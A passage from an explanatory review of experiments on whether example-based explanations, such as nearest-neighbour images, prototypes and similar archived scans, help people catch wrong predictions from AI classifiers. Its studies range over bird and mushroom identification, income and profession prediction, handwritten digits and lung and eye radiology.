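The differences in reliance appeared only among people who did at least as well as the classifier without help. This may be because weaker participants started with fewer right answers to lose.

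In a second part of the experiment, participants used only the explanation to guess what the classifier would suggest for four new photographs. When the classifier was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had suggested, people who saw neighbours correctly guessed its suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only features. Two pictures of the wrong species help people guess the classifier's suggestion but don't directly show that the suggestion is wrong. Casolin and colleagues conclude that making a model easier to predict does not necessarily lead people to rely on it more appropriately.

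### Incomes and biographies

In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported a better result for examples. They recruited 26 people, mostly through a large technology company and Twitter. Nearly three-quarters used machine learning often or considered themselves experts in it. Half judged whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000, given facts such as age, education and occupation. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

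The advice came from random forests, which were right on 80.8 percent of held-out income cases and 75.4 percent of biographies. The researchers deliberately included extra errors, so the model was right on 10 of the 16 cases participants saw. After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged all 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again with the model's prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud as they worked.

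Each participant saw feature-based explanations on eight of the cases and examples on the other eight, and the model was wrong on three cases in each set. The feature-based explanations were bars or highlighted words showing how much each feature counted. The examples were the two most similar training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

On income, participants were right 61.1 percent of the time alone, 60.6 percent with features and 71.1 percent with examples. On biographies, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 percent. Most of the advantage of examples over features came from cases where the model was wrong. The published counts for those cases work out as follows:

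| Task | Right alone | Right with features | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies | 47% | 23% | 49% |

With features, people were right about half as often as they had been alone. They did about as well with examples as they had alone, even though they changed some of their answers. On the income cases that the model got wrong, participants with examples gave up 9 of their 18 right answers and corrected 6 of their 21 wrong ones.

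The RSR results are therefore less consistent than the accuracy results. On biographies, RSR was 75 percent with examples (15 of 20 answers) and 41 percent with features (7 of 17). On income, it was 50 percent (9 of 18) and 43 percent (6 of 14), too close to distinguish with so few answers. Examples helped on income mainly when the participant and the model had made the same mistake, and RSR doesn't count those corrections.

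Chen and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in over-reliance. That is a fair description of the comparison with feature-based explanations, but no participants saw the model's prediction without an explanation.

### What the neighbours' labels added

The published counts also show when the examples helped. Chen and colleagues found that when the model had misclassified both neighbours on the screen, participants took this as a sign that the current prediction was unreliable too. The next table combines the two tasks and covers only query cases that the model got wrong.

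| What participants saw | Kept a right first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, model wrong on both neighbours | 13 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Examples, model right on at least one neighbour | 11 of 23 | 3 of 32 |
| Features | 13 of 31 | 3 of 47 |

When the model had misclassified both neighbouring examples, participants nearly always ended with the right answer. On its other errors, they did only slightly better with examples than with features, so nearly all the benefit of examples came from fewer than a third of the model's errors. The counts are small, and the cases with two misclassified neighbours may have been easier in other ways, but the pattern holds whether participants' initial answers were right or wrong.

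Participants' comments as they worked support this reading. Most of those who already disagreed with the model became more confident in their own answer after noticing that it was wrong on both neighbours. When it was wrong on only one, they compared the cases more carefully. Some also learned from the neighbours themselves. One participant rejected the model's prediction of "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as two neighbours, both professors.

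The warning was also unusually reliable, because two misclassified neighbours never appeared beside a correct prediction in 130 opportunities. Participants could therefore act on it without rejecting any good advice. Designers can't count on having such a warning. Chen and colleagues took the neighbours from the training data, and a model that has learned its training data almost perfectly will rarely misclassify any of them. A display for such a model would need neighbours from cases outside the training data, or the warning would almost never appear.

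Examples chosen in a different way can fail to warn reviewers that an output is wrong. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and predicting forest cover. According to Casolin and colleagues, feature-based explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not.

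Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so none could reveal a past mistake. Wang and Yin also always showed one example with the same predicted class as the query case and one with a different class. The examples' labels therefore could not indicate whether the prediction was right, and any benefit had to come from comparing the details of the cases.

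### Why the results conflict

The bird experiment and the income and biography experiment conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. In the bird experiment, Casolin and colleagues found that neighbours did worse than no explanation, while Chen and colleagues found in the other that neighbours did better than features. Both could be true if no explanation works best and features work worst. But in the bird experiment RSR was slightly higher with features than with neighbours, so some disagreement remains.

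The most obvious difference is that Casolin and colleagues left out labels, because labels would have given the examples group information that the features group did not have. Leaving them out makes the comparison between the two styles fairer, but it also removes the information that Chen's participants found most useful.

However, labelling the bird photographs would probably not have changed much. For 10 of the 12 birds, including four of the five that the classifier got wrong, both neighbours belonged to the species it had suggested, so the labels would have repeated its answer.

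The labels probably matched the suggestion so often because the classifier's own late layer selected the neighbours. Chen and colleagues instead chose neighbours by comparing the original facts about each person or the words of each biography, so the model's prediction had less influence on which ones appeared. Neighbours chosen this way can disagree with the model, but they are poor guides to the answer. Someone who copied the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been right only 63 percent of the time on income and 60 percent on biographies.

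Thinking aloud may also have affected the results, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who work silently might pay less attention to explanations. Participants thought aloud with both examples and features, so this cannot be the whole reason that examples did better. But two full cases take longer to study than a few highlighted words, so a procedure that keeps people reading may help more with examples. Experience with machine learning could also favour examples, by helping people see more quickly why an error on a neighbour is relevant.

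The experiments also differed in how soon people saw the advice after giving their first answer. In the bird experiment, they saw it immediately, which may have encouraged them to defend their answer. Chen's participants answered all 16 cases before seeing any advice, and often did not recognise the cases when they saw them again. This could explain why RSR was higher overall in the bird experiment, and it means only the differences within each experiment are worth comparing.

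A larger experiment on loans falls between the two in what it told people about the neighbours. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people recruited online to approve or reject loan applications. One group had no AI, one saw a random forest's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and four saw the same information with an explanation. The examples group saw the three most similar past applications, with differences from the current one highlighted. Each was shown with the model's prediction but not the true outcome, so people could not tell whether the model had been wrong about it.

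Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The model's overall accuracy was about 83 percent, but it was wrong on three of the final eight. Examples had no measurable effect on participants' accuracy, their agreement with the model or how hard they found the task. On average, people who saw the model's advice accepted about 77 percent of its wrong predictions.

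This result does not rule out a moderate effect. With about 48 people in each group, each seeing three wrong predictions, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than roughly 10 percentage points. RSR cannot be calculated because participants gave only one answer per application, after seeing the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Model right | Labels on the examples | Result when the model was wrong |
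|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | 274 | 7 of 12 | None | RSR 79% with examples, 84% with features, 89% with neither |
| Chen and colleagues, income and biographies | 26 | 10 of 16 | Model's prediction and true answer | RSR 63% with examples, 42% with features, both tasks combined |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 288 | 5 of 8 | Model's prediction | No measurable effect of examples |

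In the table, examples appear to do better when their labels reveal more, but the labels may not be the reason, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and procedures. None compared the same neighbours with and without labels, which would test the effect of labels far better than another comparison of examples with heat maps.

The loan experiment also suggests that other information on the screen can matter more than the examples. People were much more likely to follow the model when it reported high confidence, and they accepted one confident but wrong approval 85 percent of the time. Cau and Spano also describe a 2023 experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people made stock-trading decisions. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based or rule-based ones.

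### Mushrooms and clinical advice

Examples did well in another image task, so photographs themselves are probably not the problem. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) compared several explanations of an AI's mushroom classifications, where trusting a wrong answer could be fatal. Nearest-neighbour examples improved people's decisions the most. According to Casolin and colleagues, examples helped people only in identifying wrong advice, and feature-based explanations had no significant effect.

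The effects varied from one mushroom to another. Humer and colleagues found explanations particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. This fits the income and biography results, where examples helped when they exposed a problem. A study that uses only a few mushrooms or birds may therefore get very different results depending on whether the ones it picks have helpful neighbours.

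*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, by Leichtmann, Humer and Hinterreiter, describes an experiment in which some participants used an app that explained its mushroom classifications with both heat maps and examples. The paper reports that these participants performed better than those who saw no explanation, and that their trust was more appropriate. Unlike the income and biography experiment, this one compared explained predictions with unexplained ones. But because the same participants saw both heat maps and examples, it cannot show how much the examples contributed.

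The evidence on clinical advice is thinner in this group of experiments. *The Role of XAI in Advice-Taking from a Clinical Decision Support System* (Du and colleagues, 2022) compared examples with feature-based explanations. Casolin and colleagues report that it found no significant difference in how often people accepted the system's recommendations. But the overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of over-reliance, because it can be the same for both types of explanation even if people accept more wrong recommendations and fewer correct ones with one of them.

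### Can language models stand in for the participants?

Many of these questions remain open partly because experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether AI models could replace human participants. They adapted five published studies, including Chen and colleagues' study, and gave the tasks to 14 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus.

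The original cases were not available, so the researchers rebuilt the income and biography tasks from the published descriptions. Each language model judged 416 cases per task in three ways: without advice, with a random forest's prediction and a feature-based explanation, and with the prediction and two neighbours. As in the human experiment, each neighbour came with its true answer and the random forest's prediction for it.

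The researchers then ranked the three conditions by the model's overall accuracy and compared the ranking with the human one. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a condition's positions in the two rankings, and *n* is the number of conditions. With three conditions, identical rankings give 1, swapping two neighbouring positions gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

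On income, all 14 models had a positive correlation with the human order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the six possible orders of three conditions give a positive value, and models trained on similar text are not independent. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5, which could mean either that the model did better without advice than with examples, contrary to the main human result, or only that it did better with features than without advice.

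The latter would hardly count as a failure, because the human ranking is uncertain there. People were right on 61.1 percent of income cases working alone and 60.6 percent with features, a difference far too small to show which condition was better. On biographies, the language models did so well without advice that explanations could improve their results only slightly, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis.

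A test like this can show whether a display contains information that a capable reader could use, and researchers can run it easily enough to compare many designs. It is much weaker evidence about over-trust, because the main ranking uses accuracy on all cases and neither the test nor the human experiment has a condition that shows the prediction alone.

Language models also differ from people in a way that better rankings would not remove. The maze experiments suggested that people skip checking when it takes too much effort, and a language model faces no comparable choice about whether to make that effort. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement tests with people. Their results suggest particular caution when the human differences are small, because across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, the models tended to agree with the human order more often when the human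 difference was larger.

Researchers could usefully run the comparison missing from the human experiments on a model, giving it the same neighbours with and without their true labels. If the labels made no difference on a task where the model had room to improve, they would probably do little for people either. If they did help, researchers would still need to test whether people notice a contradictory label and act on it.

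## Can people spot a misclassified image by comparing it with examples?

In the bird-naming and income experiments, people worked out an answer and then decided whether to keep it. In other experiments, people see the model's label from the start and judge only whether it is right, as a reviewer signing off predictions might. Because these people give no first answer, researchers count how many right labels they accept and how many wrong ones they reject.

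Someone who guesses will accept half of the right labels and reject half of the wrong ones, so the chance level is 50 percent for each. As with RAIR and RSR, neither figure means much without the other, and a simple way to combine them is to subtract one acceptance rate from the other:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{label right})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{label wrong})$$

The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels is 0 if people guess at random or accept everything, and 100 points if they judge perfectly. If examples make people accept more labels of both kinds, the gap may hardly change even though people accept more wrong labels.

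### Handwritten digits

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three studies with handwritten digits. A convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, labelled each digit, and people rated how correct and how reasonable the label was. Some also saw the digit's nearest neighbours in the training data. To find these, the researchers multiplied the network's internal features by the weights it uses to choose a label, then looked for training digits with similar results. Two digits therefore count as close if they have similar values for the features that mattered for the prediction.

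*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) found that showing people similar digits affected their ratings only when the network's label was wrong, and made those errors seem less incorrect. People still recognised them as errors, so this falls short of over-reliance. Most adults can read a badly written 7 without help. Similar digits may make the network's mistake easier to understand without making it look right.

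*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same shift in two experiments with 349 people. It uses the same kind of explanation, and the two papers probably describe some of the same experiments, so it adds little independent support.

The neighbours did not increase trust in the classifier. Its error rate, which the researchers varied from 3 to 60 percent, had more effect. Trust fell as errors became more common, even at the low end of that range. In most of the experiments that follow, at least 43 percent of the labels were wrong, so these experiments may understate how many errors people would miss with an accurate classifier.

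### An unfamiliar script

Ford and Keane gave the digit task to 96 English speakers and added digits in Kannada, an Indian script that was presumably new to them. Participants saw 21 digits in each script, 12 with right labels and 9 with wrong ones, and rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. They saw three nearest neighbours beside each digit and, before each set, an average image of every digit in it.

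On familiar digits, people accepted almost all of the right labels and rejected 77 percent of the wrong ones. On Kannada digits, they accepted 90 percent of the right labels but rejected only 43 percent of the wrong ones, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. These figures count ratings of 4 or 5 as acceptance and 1 or 2 as rejection, and appear to leave out ratings of 3. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels fell from about 77 points on familiar digits to 33 on Kannada digits. People could still tell right Kannada labels from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned heavily towards accepting.

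People spent longer on correctly classified Kannada digits than on correctly classified familiar ones (13.3 seconds against 11.5), but about 15.4 seconds on misclassified digits in either script. They caught far fewer of the Kannada errors, yet rated the neighbours as slightly more helpful on misclassified Kannada digits than on misclassified familiar ones (3.71 against 3.49 out of 5). Trust in the system did not differ between the scripts.

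Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. But everyone saw examples, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped. It does show that three neighbours and an average image are not enough for novices to find errors reliably.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

In 2025, Ford and Keane tried changing which examples people see, since close neighbours from the predicted class can make an error look plausible. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* describes a way to choose examples that are typical of the predicted class, so that a misclassified digit looks out of place beside them. The method has six steps:

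1. Take 1,000 training images of each digit and find the patches that matter most to the network's prediction. For this the method uses LIME, which hides different combinations of patches and measures how the prediction changes.
2. Combine the results for each digit, and keep the patches that recur in roughly the same place.
3. Check these patches with SAGE, which estimates how much a feature contributes across a whole set of images. If neutralising a patch barely changes the network's confidence, discard it.
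4. Sort the remaining patches into seven groups by shape. Keep the highest-scoring patch in each group, and drop any that almost duplicate another.
5. Build a standard version of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across its training images.
6. When a new digit arrives, score training images of the predicted class by how much they differ from the standard version inside the chosen patches. Show the three with the lowest scores.

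The score in the last step is

$$L=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert M^{i}\odot(N-P_c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here *N* is a training image and *P_c* is the standard version of the predicted class *c*. Each mask *M^i* is 1 inside one patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so only differences inside the patches affect the score. The constant *ρ* was 1 in the experiment. Suppose a patch covers two pixels, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the standard version. A training image with values of 0.8 and 0.3 there has 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 added to its score.

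This formula does not include the new digit, which affects the choice through its predicted class and, if the method first shortlists close images, through that shortlist. The paper mentions a shortlist but also describes ranking every training image in the class. With the full ranking, every digit the model classified as 4 would get the same three examples, which would be prototypes rather than neighbours. Whichever method was used, the chosen examples were further from the new digit than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the standard version of the class (4.14 against 5.55).

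Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 English speakers to see either these representative examples or ordinary nearest neighbours. Each person judged 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified, from six classes that the network often confused. On the 5-point scale, people rated the correctness of misclassifications at 2.49 with representative examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of correct classifications were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35. General suspicion would have lowered those ratings too, so the representative examples seem to have helped people recognise errors.

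The effect on decisions was modest. Across all 36 digits, people judged 70 percent of the labels correctly with representative examples and 65 percent with ordinary neighbours. The paper does not report these figures separately for right and wrong labels, but if both groups accepted right labels equally often, as the ratings suggest, the difference on wrong labels would be about 10 points. People with representative examples also worked faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. This fits the account from the maze experiments that explanations reduce over-reliance by making checking easier.

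The groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction, and people rated the two kinds of examples as about equally helpful. A designer could not have told from users' answers alone which kind was better.

This experiment also had no group without examples. Ordinary neighbours made errors on familiar digits seem less wrong, so representative examples may only do less harm than ordinary neighbours, rather than help people spot errors. The method may also be hard to transfer to other images, because the Kannada digits in this data set are clean and centred. Their median still looks like a digit, but the median of many bird photographs would be a blur.

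### Objects, dogs and birds

Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people three similar images from the predicted class raised their accuracy on photographs of everyday objects but lowered it on photographs of dog breeds. They also tested heat maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's internal activity to mark important regions, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the predicted label. The table leaves out photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

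| Task | Shown with the label and confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Nothing else | 85.6% | 60.8% | 46.4 |
| Objects | GradCAM heat map | 89.1% | 59.4% | 48.5 |
| Objects | Extremal Perturbation heat map | 86.7% | 60.3% | 47.0 |
| Objects | Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 52.6 |
| Dogs | Nothing else | 75.1% | 41.7% | 16.9 |
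| Dogs | GradCAM heat map | 77.9% | 39.5% | 17.3 |
| Dogs | Extremal Perturbation heat map | 79.0% | 32.5% | 11.5 |
| Dogs | Three neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% | 12.6 |

People judged both correct and wrong labels for everyday objects most accurately when they saw neighbours. But the improvement on wrong labels was only 2.5 points, and each group made only about 300 decisions on wrong labels, too few to distinguish that improvement from no change. The improvement also came mostly from errors that already had low confidence scores. When the classifier was wrong and less than 30 percent confident, people rejected 79 percent of its labels without neighbours and 89 percent with them. When it was wrong and at least 80 percent confident, they rejected 43 percent without neighbours and 45 percent with them.

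On dog images, people who saw neighbours accepted 67 percent of wrong labels, compared with 58 percent for those who saw only the score. A rough 95 percent interval for the increase is 1 to 16 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for the similarity between decisions by the same person. One of the two heat maps had an equally bad effect, so the problem isn't limited to examples.

Overall accuracy at the classifier's real error rate would not have shown this. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that on the original mix of dog photographs, where most labels are right, people shown neighbours would judge 82.9 percent of labels correctly. That is more than with any other display, and more than the 81.1 percent they would get by automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold.

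In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to make example images more informative by marking the parts that matched the image being classified. They started with a classifier that finds the 20 nearest training images and picks their most common label. People saw up to five of those images, all from the predicted class.

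A second classifier, CHM-Corr, re-ranked the 50 nearest images by their parts. It divided the query image into 49 squares, found the matching square for each in every training image, and added up the similarity of the five best matches among the important squares. The most common label among the new top 20 became the prediction. People saw five of the images with the matching squares boxed. Another version, EMD-Corr, matched the squares by a different method.

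About 60 people tested each display, each judging 30 bird photographs drawn from equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images. The comparison group saw labels and confidence scores from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but no neighbours.

| Shown with the bird label and confidence score | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 89.9% | 41.2% | 31.1 |
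| Up to five neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 29.5 |
| Neighbours with matching parts (EMD-Corr) | 84.9% | 50.3% | 35.3 |
| Neighbours with matching parts (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 39.4 |

The 96.3 and 50.3 percent figures can be calculated from the published overall accuracy and rejection rates. In one case, both classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the wrong label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

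Much of the difference between the displays lies in how readily people said yes. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell right from wrong, which it measures with

$$d'=z(\text{share of right labels accepted})-z(\text{share of wrong labels accepted})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Applied to the group averages, it gives 1.05 without neighbours, 1.35 with plain neighbours and 1.17 with CHM-Corr's boxes. By this measure, people with plain neighbours were the best at telling right labels from wrong ones, but they accepted so many labels that they still missed two-thirds of the errors.

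The 2022 comparison between people who saw neighbours and people who didn't is also unreliable, because each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs. On everyday objects, overall accuracy was 81.6 percent without neighbours and 75.8 percent with them, where guessing would give 50 percent. The different classifiers and photographs may explain why these results contradict those from 2021. The 2021 experiment is the better test because every group judged the same classifier on the same pool of photographs.

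The effect of the boxes is easier to isolate because other groups saw the same images without them. On birds, CHM-Corr's boxes raised overall accuracy from 65.7 to 69.7 percent, and EMD-Corr's raised it from 64.1 to 67.6 percent. On everyday objects, neither method's boxes made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that boxes on irrelevant background made people doubt the prediction. They also suggest that the images chosen by matching parts gave people more evidence against a wrong label because they were more varied than plain neighbours.

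In both studies, everyone also saw photographs of the predicted class before each question, three in the 2021 study and six for each bird in the 2022 study. Even the groups without neighbours had examples to compare with the query image, so the studies tested the effect of adding close matches to more general examples. For dogs and birds, the close matches mainly led people to accept more labels.

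### Prototypes of parts

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier described earlier, also shows matching parts, but it compares them with prototypes it has learned. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use such comparisons to judge ProtoPNet's predictions. It also tested ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree, and heat maps from GradCAM and from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of an image.

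Fifty people recruited online took each test. They saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heat map | 72.4% | 32.8% | 5.2 |
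| BagNet heat map | 75.6% | 42.4% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 46.4% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 37.2% | 3.2 |

Chance is again 50 percent in each column. People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. They rejected the most wrong predictions with ProtoPNet, but their rate of 46.4 percent was no better than guessing.

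Kim and colleagues did not include a group that saw no explanation, so their results cannot show that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions. They left this group out because the species names were hidden, and people without an explanation would have had nothing to judge by. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but people may tend to answer "correct" whatever they see. In the 2022 bird experiment, people who saw no neighbours accepted 59 percent of wrong labels, compared with 54 percent for people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations in this study.

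A second test made it harder for people to agree with the classifier by default. They saw four predictions for the same bird, each with its explanation, and had to pick the right one, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. When the classifier's own prediction was right, people chose correctly 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 with ProtoTree, 45.6 with BagNet and 71.2 with GradCAM. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time with BagNet and 26.4 with GradCAM. Kim and colleagues did not include wrong predictions from the prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in this test, so its results don't show whether comparing prototypes for rival predictions helps people spot an error.

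One obstacle was that people's judgments of which images look alike didn't match the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relationship.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the tests did not present the models' reasoning faithfully. The displays hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although many such models combine evidence across classes. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in pilot tests found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoPNet, for instance, gives ten prototypes for a single prediction, each with a heat map, a score and a weight. The simplified displays limit what the results show about the models' full explanations, but reviewers would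 find the full explanations overwhelming too.

### When neighbours change a person's own answer

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on predicting a classifier's output, found another way neighbours can cause errors. The researchers showed 149 people photographs and asked whether each was related to baseball, then whether a classifier would label it as baseball. The classifier was a random forest that used features from a neural network. In the second and third blocks of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. The researchers had picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

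By the last block, people shown neighbours predicted the classifier's answer correctly on 14.3 of 20 photographs, compared with 12.8 for those without. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so anyone who could recognise baseball would have scored about 14 by assuming it was always right. The people shown neighbours scored only slightly higher than that.

This group's own answers about whether a photograph had to do with baseball were correct 98.9 percent of the time before the neighbours appeared, but only 92.4 percent and then 93.4 percent of the time with neighbours on the screen. The other group stayed at about 98 percent throughout. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours influenced how people saw the photograph. Some people may instead have mixed up the two questions and answered as they expected the classifier to. In either case, they made these mistakes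 before learning the classifier's answer for that photograph, so a retrieval tool that shows similar cases without a prediction could cause them too.

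## What happens in radiology when a model shows similar images?

Radiologists may search an archive for cases that resemble the scan they are reading and draw their own conclusions, or a model may give them a diagnosis and show a similar image to support it. Both could lead to errors, since people in the baseball experiment made more mistakes when they saw similar examples, even before they saw a prediction. But researchers have mostly tested whether archive searches help, and their studies are rarely designed to show how often participants abandoned a right answer.

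### Searching an archive for similar scans

Many diffuse lung diseases, which damage tissue across the lungs, look alike on CT, so they are an obvious use for content-based image retrieval. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), eight radiologists, half of them still in training, diagnosed scans from a set of 108. Each radiologist read 27 scans using any books and websites they liked. Between 9 and 15 months later, they read 27 different scans with the retrieval system available as well.

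The tool was a research prototype of a commercial product. It used a convolutional network to compare an area marked by the radiologist against patches from 6,542 earlier scans, then named the three most likely of 19 visual patterns, such as honeycombing. It showed similar scans for each pattern and listed diseases that could explain the most prominent pattern. This comes closer to giving an answer than a plain search does, but the radiologist still chose the disease.

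Radiologists gave the right diagnosis in 97 of 216 readings without the tool (44.9 percent) and in 100 of 214 with it (46.7 percent). A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8 to +11 percentage points, so the experiment does not show that the tool helped or hurt. The abstract reports a larger improvement in "overall accuracy", from 34.7 to 42.2 percent, but those figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up.

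Radiologists looked something up in 95 readings without the tool and in 154 with it, so the tool moved many readings into the looked-up group that they would otherwise have finished unaided. If these were easier than the readings already in that group, its average would rise even if the tool helped nobody. The average for the remaining readings rose from 52.9 to 58.3 percent, which would also happen if the readings that left were harder than the ones that stayed.

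The time saving is clearer. Average reading time fell 20 percent, from 279 to 222 seconds. After adjusting for the reader and for whether they looked anything up, Röhrich and colleagues put the reduction at 31.3 percent. Some of the reduction may come from the extra year of practice, because every radiologist used the tool in the second round. Nobody read the same scan twice, so the experiment cannot show whether the tool led anyone to change a right answer.

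### The same readers before and after

In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), eight readers, from chest specialists to doctors outside radiology, diagnosed 80 CT scans of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs. Two weeks later they read the same scans again, this time alongside the three most similar scans from the archive, each with its diagnosis. A deep-learning program chose the similar scans by comparing how much of each disease pattern the lungs contained and where it was.

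Diagnostic accuracy rose from 46.1 to 60.9 percent overall, and from 52.4 to 72.8 percent for usual interstitial pneumonia, one of the four diseases in the archive. AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, a trade news report, describes one scan for which all three retrieved cases had the correct diagnosis. Four readers who had misdiagnosed the scan corrected themselves, and the other four kept their correct diagnosis.

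A 14.8-point rise in accuracy over 640 readings is a net gain of about 95 right answers. Readers might have corrected 95 wrong answers and lost no right ones, or corrected 135 and changed 40 right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the second would involve a good deal of harm.

Readers also agreed with each other more. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement, rose from 0.32 to 0.47. This is an improvement only if they converged on the right answers, since three retrieved scans with the same wrong diagnosis could also bring readers into agreement.

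The retrieval tool probably worked better in this experiment than it would on new patients. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) point out that the 80 query scans came from the tool's own database, and that such tools do better on cases they have already seen. They report that the tool's results matched the disease class of the query scan 80 percent of the time, so a fair number of the retrieved cases had a different disease even under these favourable conditions.

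Böttcher and colleagues tested a different tool, sold by Siemens, with two radiology residents. Both residents read the same 14 scans without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. Their correct answers rose from 10 of 28 to 13 of 28, and all of the improvement came from one resident. The other was right on five scans both times, which could mean that the tool changed nothing or that gains and losses cancelled out. The abstract compares 35.7 percent with 53.6 percent, but the second figure comes from sessions with other patients, in which using the tool was optional.

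An earlier test of a prototype from the same company found larger gains. Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *AI co-pilot*, gave five residents 50 CT scans, mostly of rare lung diseases, and let them name up to three diagnoses for each. On average, the residents included the right diagnosis for 9.2 scans without the tool and for 16.8 when they used it at least three months later. None did worse overall, although one improved only from 10 to 11. They took about 22 percent longer per scan with the tool.

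These residents had no reference material in the first round, but the tool they used later had a medical reference work built in. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021) also compared working without references to using a tool that included a textbook. That tool could also narrow its list by clinical details such as smoking. Its three novice users improved from 18, 28 and 44 percent to 84, 82 and 90 percent. A textbook alone might have produced many of these gains, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the similar images.

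### Masses around the eye

Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*. They let radiologists use their normal references in both conditions and varied which condition came first. The masses they chose are rare, and 28 of their 36 radiologists had little or no experience reading such scans.

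Each radiologist diagnosed eight MRI cases from a set of 48, four with the search tool available and four without. Half the radiologists had the tool for their first four cases and half for their last four. Six radiologists read each case, three with the tool available and three without. They could all use Google and sites such as Radiopaedia throughout.

The tool used a vision transformer, a type of neural network, to rank diseases by how closely their stored images resembled the query image. Its archive held images of 77 diseases, all from cases with confirmed diagnoses. A specialist marked the readers' answers without knowing which readers had used the tool, and counted as wrong only mistakes that would have affected treatment.

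Radiologists were right in 91 of 144 readings without the tool (63.2 percent) and in 106 of 144 with it (73.6 percent). The difference only just reached statistical significance. Average reading time was 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it.

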